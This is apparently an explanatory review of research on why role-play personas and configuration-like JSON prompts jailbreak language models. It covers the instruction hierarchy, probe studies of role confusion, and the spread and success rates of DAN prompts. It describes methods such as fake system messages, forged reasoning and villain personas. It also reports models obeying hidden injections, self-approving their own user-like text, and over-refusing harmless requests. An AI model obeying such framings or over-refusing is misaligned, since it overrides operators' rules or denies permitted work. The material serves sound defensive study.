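# Role-play and JSON-structured prompts as jailbreaks of language models

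## How models rank instructions, and where personas and JSON come in

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Some jailbreaks rely on persona framing, which asks the model to answer as a character or within a fiction. Others rely on a structured format such as JSON, a machine-readable notation that pairs names with values and that programs use to exchange data. An attacker can also combine the two, as in Policy Puppetry, which the security company HiddenLayer published in 2025.

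Developers of chat models have written rules for whose instructions should take priority in a conflict. Under these rules, a user's message has the same priority whether it asks for an answer in character or is written in JSON to look like a configuration file. In practice, however, personas and JSON sometimes change which instructions a model follows, and the explanation starts with what the model receives as input.

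### One string, divided by tags

A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives them as one continuous string, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). That string contains the operator's instructions, the user's questions, the model's own earlier replies and any web page it has fetched. People can tell their own thoughts from another person's speech because the two reach them by different routes, whereas a model receives everything by the same route.

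Role tags restore some structure. They are special markers that label each piece of text with its source, called a role. The common roles are system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool (whatever a program returns, such as search results or a web page). Models that reason before answering have another tag for that private reasoning. OpenAI adds a developer role for companies that build applications on its models.

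The provider's software inserts these tags, and users of a commercial service cannot. If a user types out a real tag, the software breaks it up, so the model may receive ordinary tokens that spell the tag instead of the marker itself. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can write any tags they like. An attacker of a commercial chatbot has to rely on text in the user's turn that reads as if it came from a more trusted source.

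Roles also began with text that resembled dialogue. In 2020, GPT-3 might respond to a simple sum with another sum, because it only continued the text. Users got answers by typing the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which worked because the training data contained dialogues laid out that way. In 2022, ChatGPT turned those labels into markers inserted by software, and engineers later added tags for tools and private reasoning as they needed them. Ye and colleagues say that nobody really planned this system, yet much now depends on it, including which text a model treats as trustworthy and which it treats as its own. Their measurements of models' internal activity suggest that models still rely heavily on resemblance to tell roles apart.

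### What authority each role should carry

OpenAI publishes its intended ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing in any message |
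| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The builder of the application, plus some defaults | Root and system |
| User | The person using the application, plus some defaults | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |
| None | Tool output, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text, images | Carries no weight unless a higher instruction lends it some |

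In this document, OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-level text change how it interprets higher-level principles. One example it lists is an attempt to confuse the model into playing a different persona. Even a genuine system message announcing a special testing mode with all safety policies off should not override a root rule.

The first Model Spec, from 2024, was blunter about format. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, quotes its rule that the model should treat quoted text in any message, explicitly including JSON, YAML and XML, as untrusted data, and any instructions inside it as information only. Under this rule, wrapping a request in JSON should lower its authority, if it changes anything. An attacker who uses JSON to imitate a configuration file is counting on the model to give the request more authority.

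OpenAI has since revised the document several times. The latest revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, reorganises it around five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changelog also records an update to the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the levels in the table probably still broadly apply. However, they describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits current models do not yet fully reflect the revised text. The 2025 version carried much the same caveat.

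### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

"Prompt injection" means text from a low-trust source that a model obeys as if it came from a higher-trust one. The term describes how a piece of text got its authority, whereas "jailbreak" describes what the model outputs, though people often use both terms loosely.

Jailbreaks and injections can occur separately. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper article from November 2026, describes users who ask a model to act as a fictional character or an expert free of the usual restrictions. If that works, the user has jailbroken the model, but nobody has posed as the system or the developer. Suppose instead that the owner of an agent (a model that can use tools) asks it to summarize a web page that contains a hidden line telling it to send an email. If the agent sends the email, it has treated an instruction from the web page as if it came from the owner. This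 is an injection but, on most readings, not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids sending emails.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap when a user's message imitates a more trusted source to lift a rule. In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper about training models to rank instructions, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) test a family of attacks they call impersonation, in which the user's text contains a fake system message that hands authority to the attacker. This method makes the attack a prompt injection, and it is also a jailbreak if it gets forbidden content out of the model. JSON jailbreaks that look like configuration files belong in this overlap, but a plain role-play request may not, which matters when explaining why each works.

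Injections can also be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model in the user's turn. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. A role tag records the channel by which text arrived, which is usually but not always a good guide to who wrote it. In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary, without noticing a last line that tells the assistant to search the user's email and forward what it finds to a stranger. The article arrives under the user tag, though the user did not write it. The recommended reply is to summarise the article, point out the odd line and ask whether the user wants it done.

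### The priority rule and a secret PIN

The rule that instructions from more trusted roles win when instructions conflict has a name, the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. Guo and colleagues give it a formal version. They rank the roles system, developer, user, tool, from most to least trusted, and treat the instructions from each role as a set: all the responses that would satisfy that role. Call the set for the *i*-th role *C*ᵢ. The model starts with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranking:

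*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets;
*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

The symbol ∩ stands for overlap. At each step, the model keeps only the responses that the next role would also accept. If none would remain, it skips that role. The model may give any response that remains at the end.

Take a case close to the one in the paper. The system message contains the PIN 1234 and forbids the model to state it. The user asks for a reply in JSON, with the PIN in it. (The PIN is a harmless stand-in here for anything a rule might protect.)

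The rule applies the system's set first, which excludes every response containing 1234. The user's set contains only responses that are valid JSON and include 1234. No response is in both sets, so the rule skips the user's set entirely. This keeps the PIN secret but also drops the request for JSON. Read literally, the rule then treats every response without the PIN as equally acceptable, whether it is a refusal in plain prose, a refusal in JSON or an unrelated poem.

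The user asked for the PIN and for JSON, and only the request for the PIN conflicts with the system message. A sensible model would therefore answer in valid JSON and leave out the PIN, perhaps with an empty value or a brief refusal in its place. Any program waiting for the reply could then read it.

Applying the rule to instructions one at a time fixes this. Some JSON responses leave out the PIN, so the model follows the format request. No permitted response contains the PIN, so the model ignores only the request to reveal it. Guo and colleagues describe their formula as ignoring the conflicting instructions, which fits this reading better than the formula itself does. OpenAI likewise has the model collect candidate instructions, discard those that conflict with higher-ranked ones, and follow the rest. This still requires judgement, because instructions can't always be separated cleanly.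 A request for a field named "pin", for example, is partly about format and partly about disclosure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, asks models to respect the spirit of higher-ranked instructions as well as the letter, which would rule out spelling the PIN backwards in an otherwise acceptable JSON object.

The same reasoning applies if the user asks for a persona instead of JSON, such as by telling the model to talk like a pirate and give the PIN. The model can talk like a pirate without revealing the PIN, so it should keep the accent and withhold the number. The rule applies to the whole response, so the PIN is still disclosed if the pirate character says "1234".

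In theory, persona framing and JSON don't help an attacker, so when they succeed, something has gone wrong that the formula doesn't account for. There are at least two possible failures. The first is in attribution. The model has to identify which role each piece of text belongs to before it can rank anything. Suppose the user's message includes a convincing imitation of a system message that permits disclosure, and the model takes it for a real one. Two system instructions now conflict, and under OpenAI's tie-break the later instruction wins when authority is equal. A model that then followed the ranking perfectly would reveal the PIN. The second is in compliance. The model correctly identifies the text as a user's request but complies anyway, for instance because its training against disclosure never covered a pirate persona. These failures need different fixes, and much of the disagreement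 about such jailbreaks is about which one is happening.

The PIN case is also easier for the model than most real jailbreaks, because its rule is in the system message, in the same string as the attack. Root rules, such as those against helping with weapons, come from the Model Spec, and OpenAI trains its models to follow them. Unless an operator also writes these rules into the system message, the string doesn't contain the higher-priority rule that a user's request would break, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

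### Why nobody can simply ban them

A provider could in principle train a model to refuse all role-play and structured text, but customers would lose much of what they use the model for.

Developers routinely give the model a role to play in their products. OpenAI's examples include a shop assistant that steers customers towards the shop's products, a car salesman and an algebra tutor. In the tutoring example, the developer tells the model to give hints but never the full solution, and a pupil then demands that it ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The correct response is to keep acting as a tutor. The persona helps convey the developer's restriction, so a model that refused personas would be harder for its developer to control. Users also have harmless reasons to request personas, such as wanting the model to talk like a pirate.

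Structured text is even harder to do without. OpenAI notes that developers typically require a precise format when software consumes a model's output, and models call external tools through JSON messages. *IH-Challenge* includes some training tasks in which the system message requires valid JSON and the attacker tries to get the model to answer in any other format.

Allowing personas and JSON only from developers would not work well either. A programmer may test an idea by typing a JSON request into the user's turn, and a novelist may want dialogue for a murderer. Developers can also send user messages themselves, so the input to a model running behind an application often doesn't show whether there is a separate end user.

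A model that is too suspicious will refuse requests that the rules allow, which is called over-refusal. Guo and colleagues test for it with requests that look forbidden but are allowed. In one task, the model holds a secret PIN and the user wants a dummy four-digit number for testing. In another, the system message supplies a password and adds that it is not confidential. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, handled 79% of the over-refusal test correctly before any extra training. A defence that relies on surface features, such as a mention of a PIN, a persona or a curly bracket, risks increasing over-refusal.

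### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have worked on a stated set of requests. For example, Kumari writes that Anthropic reported that filters called Constitutional Classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Such figures are hard to compare because the rate depends on the requests, the judge and the number of attempts.

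Even for a single model, the attack success rate can vary widely with the requests used in the test. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5-Mini on two academic tests in which a user's message conflicts with a developer's. The model resisted the user in 98% of cases on Gandalf Password and 76% on TensorTrust, which correspond to attack success rates of 2% and 24%. Readers who saw only one of these results would judge the model very differently from readers who saw only the other.

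For open-ended harmful content, researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Guo and colleagues show that this judge can be wrong. In one of their examples, the system message asked for a sentiment label in lower case, the attacker asked for a capital letter, and the model correctly answered in lower case, but the judge counted the attack as a success. In another, the system message required JSON, and the attacker staged a conversation in which the assistant had already switched to plain text. The model stuck to JSON, and the judge again counted the attack as a success. Judges read the attack along with the reply, so an attack built to confuse the target model may well confuse the judge too.

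To avoid this, the team graded its training tasks with short computer programs, which have the opposite weakness. In the PIN tasks, the programs count only the exact four-digit sequence as a leak, so a model that wrote the number out in words would pass.

The number of attempts probably causes the most confusion. Model outputs vary from run to run, and a prompt that fails once may work on a repeat or after a small change. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack their models, let them revise their attacks as they went, and paid bounties for successes. Against GPT-5-Mini, the attackers made about 33 attempts per task on average and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, but on only 1.5% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of working, at least one of 33 attempts would succeed about 39% of the time, which is close to the observed 36.2%. The per-attempt rate might be more relevant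 to a company that expects one careless try per user, while the per-task rate is more relevant if it expects determined attackers who keep trying.

None of these figures measures how much harm a successful attack would do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has published a first framework for measuring this, covering jailbreaks of models' cybersecurity safeguards. As Kumari describes it, the framework scores a working jailbreak on the capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is for others to find. A leaked PIN would score close to zero for the capability unlocked, however often the attack worked.

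## The view that models judge authority by how text sounds

Either wrong attribution or plain disobedience could lead a model to reveal the PIN, but Ye and colleagues think wrong attribution causes most of the harm. On their account, a model works out who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and the role tag is only one clue among several. In what they call role confusion, the model internally treats text as coming from the role it resembles, whatever its tag says, and gives it that role's authority.

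Outputs alone can't settle whether models judge authority by how text sounds. Several earlier studies moved an instruction from the system message to the user's turn and found that the output often stayed the same. This could happen because the model didn't detect the move, or because it did but ignored the ranking of system messages above user messages. Ye and colleagues therefore examined the model's internals.

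### Reading a role from a model's activations

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which carry what the model has computed about that token so far. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the text, in this case its role.

Ordinary chat logs would make poor training data for such a probe. Text under the user tag nearly always reads like a question or a request, and text under the reasoning tag reads like someone thinking aloud, so a probe could score well by learning only the style. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text that belongs to no role. They sampled 250 passages from public collections of web text and other training data, and wrapped each one in each of five kinds of tag (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). The five copies share every word, so a probe can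 tell them apart only by the tag's effect on the activations of the words inside it. The team left out the activations of the tags themselves, and added random filler so that a token's position did not reveal its tag.

For a token with activations *h*, the probe gives each role *r* a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

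The probe learns the weights *w*ᵣ and the constant *b*ᵣ in training, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. The probe is called linear because it only weights the activations and adds them up. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role a token's "Userness", and name the scores for the other roles in the same way. When they write that a model "perceives" text as its own reasoning, they mean only that the reasoning score is high.

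The researchers accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web text it had not seen and identified roles in real conversations, which were absent from its training data.

### When the tag and the style disagree

The main demonstration uses gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, and a harmless conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, a probe scored the model's reasoning 85% as reasoning on average, the user's text 3% and the assistant's replies 5%. The reasoning text still scored 83% after the team removed every tag, so the probe was not responding only to the effect of tags. The team then put the whole conversation inside user tags, roughly the situation of an attacker who can write only in the user's turn. The reasoning text scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

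The probe could not have learned what reasoning sounds like, because its training passages were the same in every role. The style of the reasoning must therefore shift the model's activations in the same direction as a real reasoning tag does. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal feature for "this is my reasoning", which either the tag or the style can activate.

The first test used only one chat, about tomatoes, so they repeated it with 200 conversations from public datasets and four open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B). This time they put everything in tool tags, to mimic a web page containing a line that reads like a user's request. The users' text still scored between 76% and 88% on Userness, compared with 84% to almost 100% under the correct tags, and the tool score never exceeded 20%. Userness would have dropped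 to about zero if it depended only on the tags. The tags had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which still scored 85–98% as assistant text.

The tags had some effect. Moving user-style text from user tags to tool tags lowered its Userness from 99.7% to 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b, but only from 88.2% to 85.2% in gpt-oss-120b.

### Adding up the clues

A small sum shows how a tag can work well on neutral text and still lose to style. Take only two roles, user and tool. The odds are the ratio of their probabilities, and under the probe's formula the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the tag and the style each shift the activations by a fixed amount, their effects on the log-odds simply add up (leaving out the constant):

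log-odds of user against tool = contribution of the tag + contribution of the style

Suppose a user tag contributes +2, a tool tag −2, and the style of a direct request +3.5. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Text | Tag | Tag's contribution | Style's contribution | Log-odds | Probability of "user" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral web text | User | +2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |
| Neutral web text | Tool | −2 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
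| Direct request | User | +2 | +3.5 | +5.5 | 99.6% |
| Direct request | None | 0 | +3.5 | +3.5 | 97% |
| Direct request | Tool | −2 | +3.5 | +1.5 | 82% |

The tag is enough to classify the neutral text correctly, but a direct request in tool tags still looks like user text. Real activations are surely less tidy than this, but Ye and colleagues found that scores for untagged text often fell between those for correctly and incorrectly tagged text, as we would expect from a sum of this kind.

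The same arithmetic suggests why a partial fix might not last. Training that doubled the tag's contribution to ±4 would lower the direct request in tool tags to 38%, but an attacker who then found wording worth +5 would raise it to 73%. As long as authority depends on the total of tag and wording, the tag has to outweigh the most role-like text anyone can write, and nobody knows how role-like that text could be.

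### From scores to behaviour

A probe reading matters for security only if it correlates with what the model then does. To check whether it does, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the instruction the same but placed it in one of 212 framings, which varied in layout, separators and the stated source of the text. They then measured the average Userness of the instruction alone.

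Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between. Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the 212 framings but all of the top 5% by Userness. The plain-text claim alone changed how the model internally represented the same instruction.

Some framings may be more effective for other reasons and also happen to score high on Userness. A regression that held the claimed role constant addressed part of this concern. Userness still predicted success, with each extra ten percentage points multiplying the odds by about 1.8. But at equal Userness, a framing that claimed to come from the user still had about 2.3 times the odds of success of one that claimed to come from the assistant. Either the probe misses part of the role signal, or such claims also work in some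 other way. The 1,000 trials also reuse the same 212 framings and a single instruction, which limits their variety.

The team's best evidence that style itself matters comes from forged text that imitates a model's private reasoning. This text worked on 61% of a standard set of harmful requests, but on only 10% after a rewrite that kept the argument and removed the style.

### Why a model would learn this

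In ordinary training data, a text's role tag agrees with everything else about the text, so a model has little reason to depend on the tag. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to distinguish system text from user text in a controlled setting. The models often relied on two shortcuts, the type of task in the text and how close the text was to the start of the input. Adding more varied training examples helped somewhat, but tended to patch one shortcut after another. Changing the position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's position, worked better. It gave the model a signal of the boundary between roles that did not depend on wording.

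Ye and colleagues found the position shortcut in the activations of gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. A genuine system message, correctly tagged but placed 100 tokens in, scored about 5%. This might explain why long system messages lose influence over a model, as earlier researchers had reported.

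Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention a known pattern in which Anthropic's Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command, then in later turns treats it as an instruction from the user. An agent that needs a person's approval before acting could in effect approve its own request this way.

### Weak labels and social cues

If models distinguish roles poorly, they should often follow the user's message over the system message when the two conflict, even when nobody is attacking. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Control Illusion* with harmless conflicts. They gave six models tasks such as writing a blog post, with one formatting instruction in the system message and a conflicting one in the user's turn, for example at least ten sentences and fewer than five. A program could then check which instruction the model had followed.

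When there was no conflict, the models followed such instructions 75–91% of the time. In a conflict, they obeyed the system message 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model. Stating in the system message that the model must always follow the instruction helped most of the models, but the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the simpler prompts. Larger models did not always do better, as GPT-4o averaged 40.8% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 45.8%. All six models are now several generations old, and OpenAI has since trained models directly on conflicts between roles, as in *IH-Challenge*.

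The team then put both instructions into a single user message and attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. The table gives the share of responses that followed the instruction from the higher-ranked source, among responses that satisfied exactly one of the two.

| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
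|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues, which models pick up from ordinary text, influence them more strongly than the system and user labels do. Some of their results don't support a claim that strong. The team swapped which instruction got the higher status, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. Measured against that baseline, the chief executive's status hardly affected Qwen, and Claude followed the intern more often than the chief executive. GPT-4o-mini responded to every cue, but only the majority cue clearly moved all three models in the expected direction.

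The more informative results are in the system column, where Qwen and Claude are far below 50%. In most conflicts, they followed the user over the system message. The user's turn also contained the task and came later in the input, and either of these could have made the models more likely to follow it.

These results fit the view that models judge authority by the content of a text, but they don't establish role confusion. A model can give weight to a chief executive's wishes while correctly recognizing that the user is reporting them. The tests also never set an instruction from a supposed executive against a real system message. The conflicts were about formatting, and Geng and colleagues left safety rules out of the study.

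### Does this extend to JSON?

Models may treat text laid out like a configuration file as coming from whoever configures the system. If so, role confusion would explain why configuration-like JSON jailbreaks succeed. But this is an inference, because none of these experiments focused mainly on such JSON. The closest parallel in the work of Ye and colleagues is the variation in layout among the 212 framings, some of which copied the chat headers of other models.

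Their result on position even counts somewhat against the guess. If gpt-oss-20b recognises system text mainly by its place at the start of the input, a configuration file in the user's turn comes too late to pass as system text, however official it looks. Ye and colleagues note that training on system messages differs a lot between models, so other models may rely more on style.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI come a little closer to this topic. They adapted the role probe to measure how strongly injected text registers as system text in two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They tested 2,000 attacks on each model, placed in otherwise plausible documents such as support tickets. At least one attack contains text presented as configuration. They report the chance that a randomly chosen attack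 scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The role probe reached 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for attacks that succeeded, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed. Successful injections therefore stood out more as system text, as role confusion predicts, though the gap on Gemma was small. Gupta and Tembey warn that the scores may partly reflect differences in wording, length or type of attack. They had also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, so the collection isn't a natural sample.

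Researchers could test this view directly by changing only the format of a request. They could put the same statement permitting disclosure of the PIN in the user's turn, once as prose and once as JSON resembling a configuration file, and record the probe's system score and how often the model reveals the PIN. If both were higher with the JSON version, role confusion would be a good explanation of the format's effect. If only the disclosures increased, the format would have to be working some other way.

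### How far the probes can be trusted

The four probed models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters and are probably much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't read. The clearest results come from gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues say is especially good at separating all the roles. They report that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but that fewer cleanly separated reasoning. The reasoning results of 85%, 83% and 85% are therefore best read as showing that the effect can occur, and the tool-tag results as better evidence that it is widespread.

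The more serious limit is that the probe is linear. It shows that style moves the activations in the same direction as a tag, but not that the model has lost the real tag. The model might still encode the tag in another pattern of activations, which a different probe could read, but fail to use it. Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. This claim is stronger than their results support, since changing the tag did shift the scores.

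The programmer Willison (2026) took the work to confirm that models cannot distinguish privileged text from untrusted input. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* that models learn to recognise the style of each role's text as well as its tags. Schneier's account is closer to what the probes found.

Probes can also detect a different feature from the one intended. Gupta and Tembey cite a case in which the length, position or surface appearance of a text could explain a probe's near-perfect score at detecting injections. The role probes are trained on identical passages wrapped in different tags, which prevents this problem in training, but the attacks they later score still differ from one another in many ways.

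### Misperceiving the source, or perceiving it and disobeying

Ye and colleagues say the failure is one of perception rather than obedience. The probe's reading, taken before the model produces any output, supports their view because it predicts fairly well what the model will do. The instruction stayed the same throughout the agent trials, so its content can't explain the difference between 2% and 70%.

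However, a high Userness score is not enough for an attack to work. In gpt-oss-20b, user-style text in tool tags scores 88% as user text, but ordinary injections posing as user commands succeeded only 26% of the time in a separate test on 100 web pages. On every other model tested, they succeeded 0–2% of the time.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can identify that the text came from a web page, or it can refuse requests that look like a known attack. They think current models mostly do the latter, which works until an attacker rephrases the request. If they are right, models that now resist forged reasoning have learned to flag text that doesn't quite sound like their own, but are still poor at identifying where it came from. This also increases over-refusal, because a model that flags every request to upload a file will flag its owner's requests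 too.

Memorisation is a plausible explanation for failed attacks, but it makes the theory hard to refute because it can account for any failure, while every success counts as role confusion. A useful test would be whether new attacks that no model could have memorised fail when the probe predicts they should succeed.

There is also evidence that models sometimes recognise a risk and go ahead anyway. Gupta and Tembey report a result by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had met an injection that a probe flagged. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. These cases are hard to describe as simple failures to notice, although recognising that a text is risky isn't the same as registering its role.

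Results from Geng and colleagues also suggest that noticing a conflict between system and user messages helps only if the model has learned what to do about it. Llama-70B mentioned the conflict in about 20% of its responses, more than any other model. When it did, it followed the user 38% of the time and the system message 31% of the time. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict less often, but when it did, it followed the user in under 1% of cases. Geng and colleagues credit this to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

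Both failures probably occur, in proportions that differ between models and attacks. To separate them, researchers would have to change a model's internal role signal directly while leaving the text alone. If they shifted the activations of a line on a web page towards "tool" and the agent stopped obeying it, misperception would have been the cause. Ye and colleagues instead changed the wording or the framing, which can alter more than the perceived role. Gupta and Tembey also call for causal tests.

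The right fix depends on whether the model mistakes the source of a text or recognizes the source and disobeys anyway. A model that mistakes the source will apply even a perfect ranking of sources to the wrong text, so training it on the ranking may achieve little. If it recognizes the source and disobeys, the obvious remedy is more training on conflicts between sources. Plain role-play is probably a case of disobedience, because the user isn't posing as a more trusted source.

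## The view that safety training does not reach every character and style

An older explanation fits plain role-play requests better than role confusion does. On this view, a model complies because its refusal training was too weak or too narrow.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

The standard form of this explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining teaches a chat model to continue text from a vast collection, instruction training teaches it to do what users ask, and safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why the refusals fail.

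"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes a failure mode called competing objectives, in which a prompt can force a choice between refusing and doing something that the rest of training strongly rewards. Instructions about how to play a character look harmless, and instruction training rewards a model for following them. Once a reply has started in the character's voice, a sudden refusal is also unlikely because pretraining text rarely continues that way.

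The other failure mode described in *Jailbroken* is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form that none of its refusal examples used. The paper's main example is text in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Wei and colleagues also list requests for unusual output formats, including JSON.

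They were thinking of replies in JSON, whereas many jailbreaks in this field put the request itself into JSON. The argument applies to these requests too if safety training included few harmful requests formatted as data. Outsiders can't check whether that is true of commercial models, and developers have probably added such examples since 2023.

The two causes also overlap. *Jailbroken* lists JSON output under mismatched generalisation, but labels one of its JSON attacks as a way of dictating the reply's style. It attributes such attacks to competing objectives, because a model's usual refusal doesn't fit the dictated style. A persona could likewise succeed through mismatched generalisation, if safety training included few villains.

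### What each cause does to the odds of a refusal

A common method of safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to this trade-off. Let π₀ be the earlier model, *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version of the method, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability of

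π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the earlier model's odds of refusing by a factor that depends on how much more reward a refusal gets than a harmful answer. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the factor is 148 for requests that safety training covers.

| Request | Odds of refusing before | Factor from training | Odds after | Chance of refusal |
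|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 1 to 4 | 148 | 37 to 1 | 97% |
| Addressed to a villain | 1 to 1,000 | 148 | 1 to 7 | 13% |
| In a form training missed | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Asking a model to play a villain creates competing objectives. Safety training favours refusal as strongly as it does for ordinary requests, but villains so rarely decline that this isn't enough to make the model refuse. A prompt in an unfamiliar format, such as a JSON structure, exposes mismatched generalisation, where the tendency to refuse does not carry over to the new format. More varied training examples would help with unfamiliar formats. Villain role-play requires training that favours refusal more strongly, which may also make the model refuse harmless fiction.

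Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks on 32 harmful requests. To check for competing objectives, they compared two attacks with near-copies that lacked the element thought to make them work. An attack that told GPT-4 to open its reply agreeably worked on 22% of requests, while a copy with a neutral opening worked on 6%. An attack that ruled out the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, while a copy with the rules reversed worked on none. The differences are five and eight requests, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

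Their evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, and 91% of its replies to one such attack were too unclear to classify. GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%, so its extra ability had created a new weakness. Role-play attacks worked better on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they don't seem to depend on advanced abilities in the same way.

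### How "Do Anything Now" spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were soon sharing jailbreaks for it. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which asks the model to play a character that is free of its rules. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Fewer than ten of these dated from December 2022. The earliest prompt in the main DAN family appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later.

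Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The prompts also grew longer, and their length peaked in months when OpenAI updated its models.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording and tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest. They combined each prompt with 390 questions and asked each combination five times, for 107,250 samples per model. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one. The 41% is high because the questions cover topics such as political lobbying, which OpenAI's policy restricted but the model discussed freely. On questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

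The average success rate of the same jailbreaks dropped to 10.3% on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model still answered 41.6% of the questions without a jailbreak, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. It also refused simple sums when they came with jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method.

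Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Every role-play attack failed against it, but it also refused a harmless control request when the same attacks were applied to it. In both cases, the model seems to have learned to refuse prompts that look like familiar jailbreaks, so it misses attacks with new wording and blocks harmless requests. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary requests for games and stories, so it would be hard to filter them by topic.

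### The assistant as a learned character

*Jailbroken* proposes that a persona outweighs the model's tendency to refuse. A related explanation is that only the assistant character has this tendency, and a persona request replaces that character with another.

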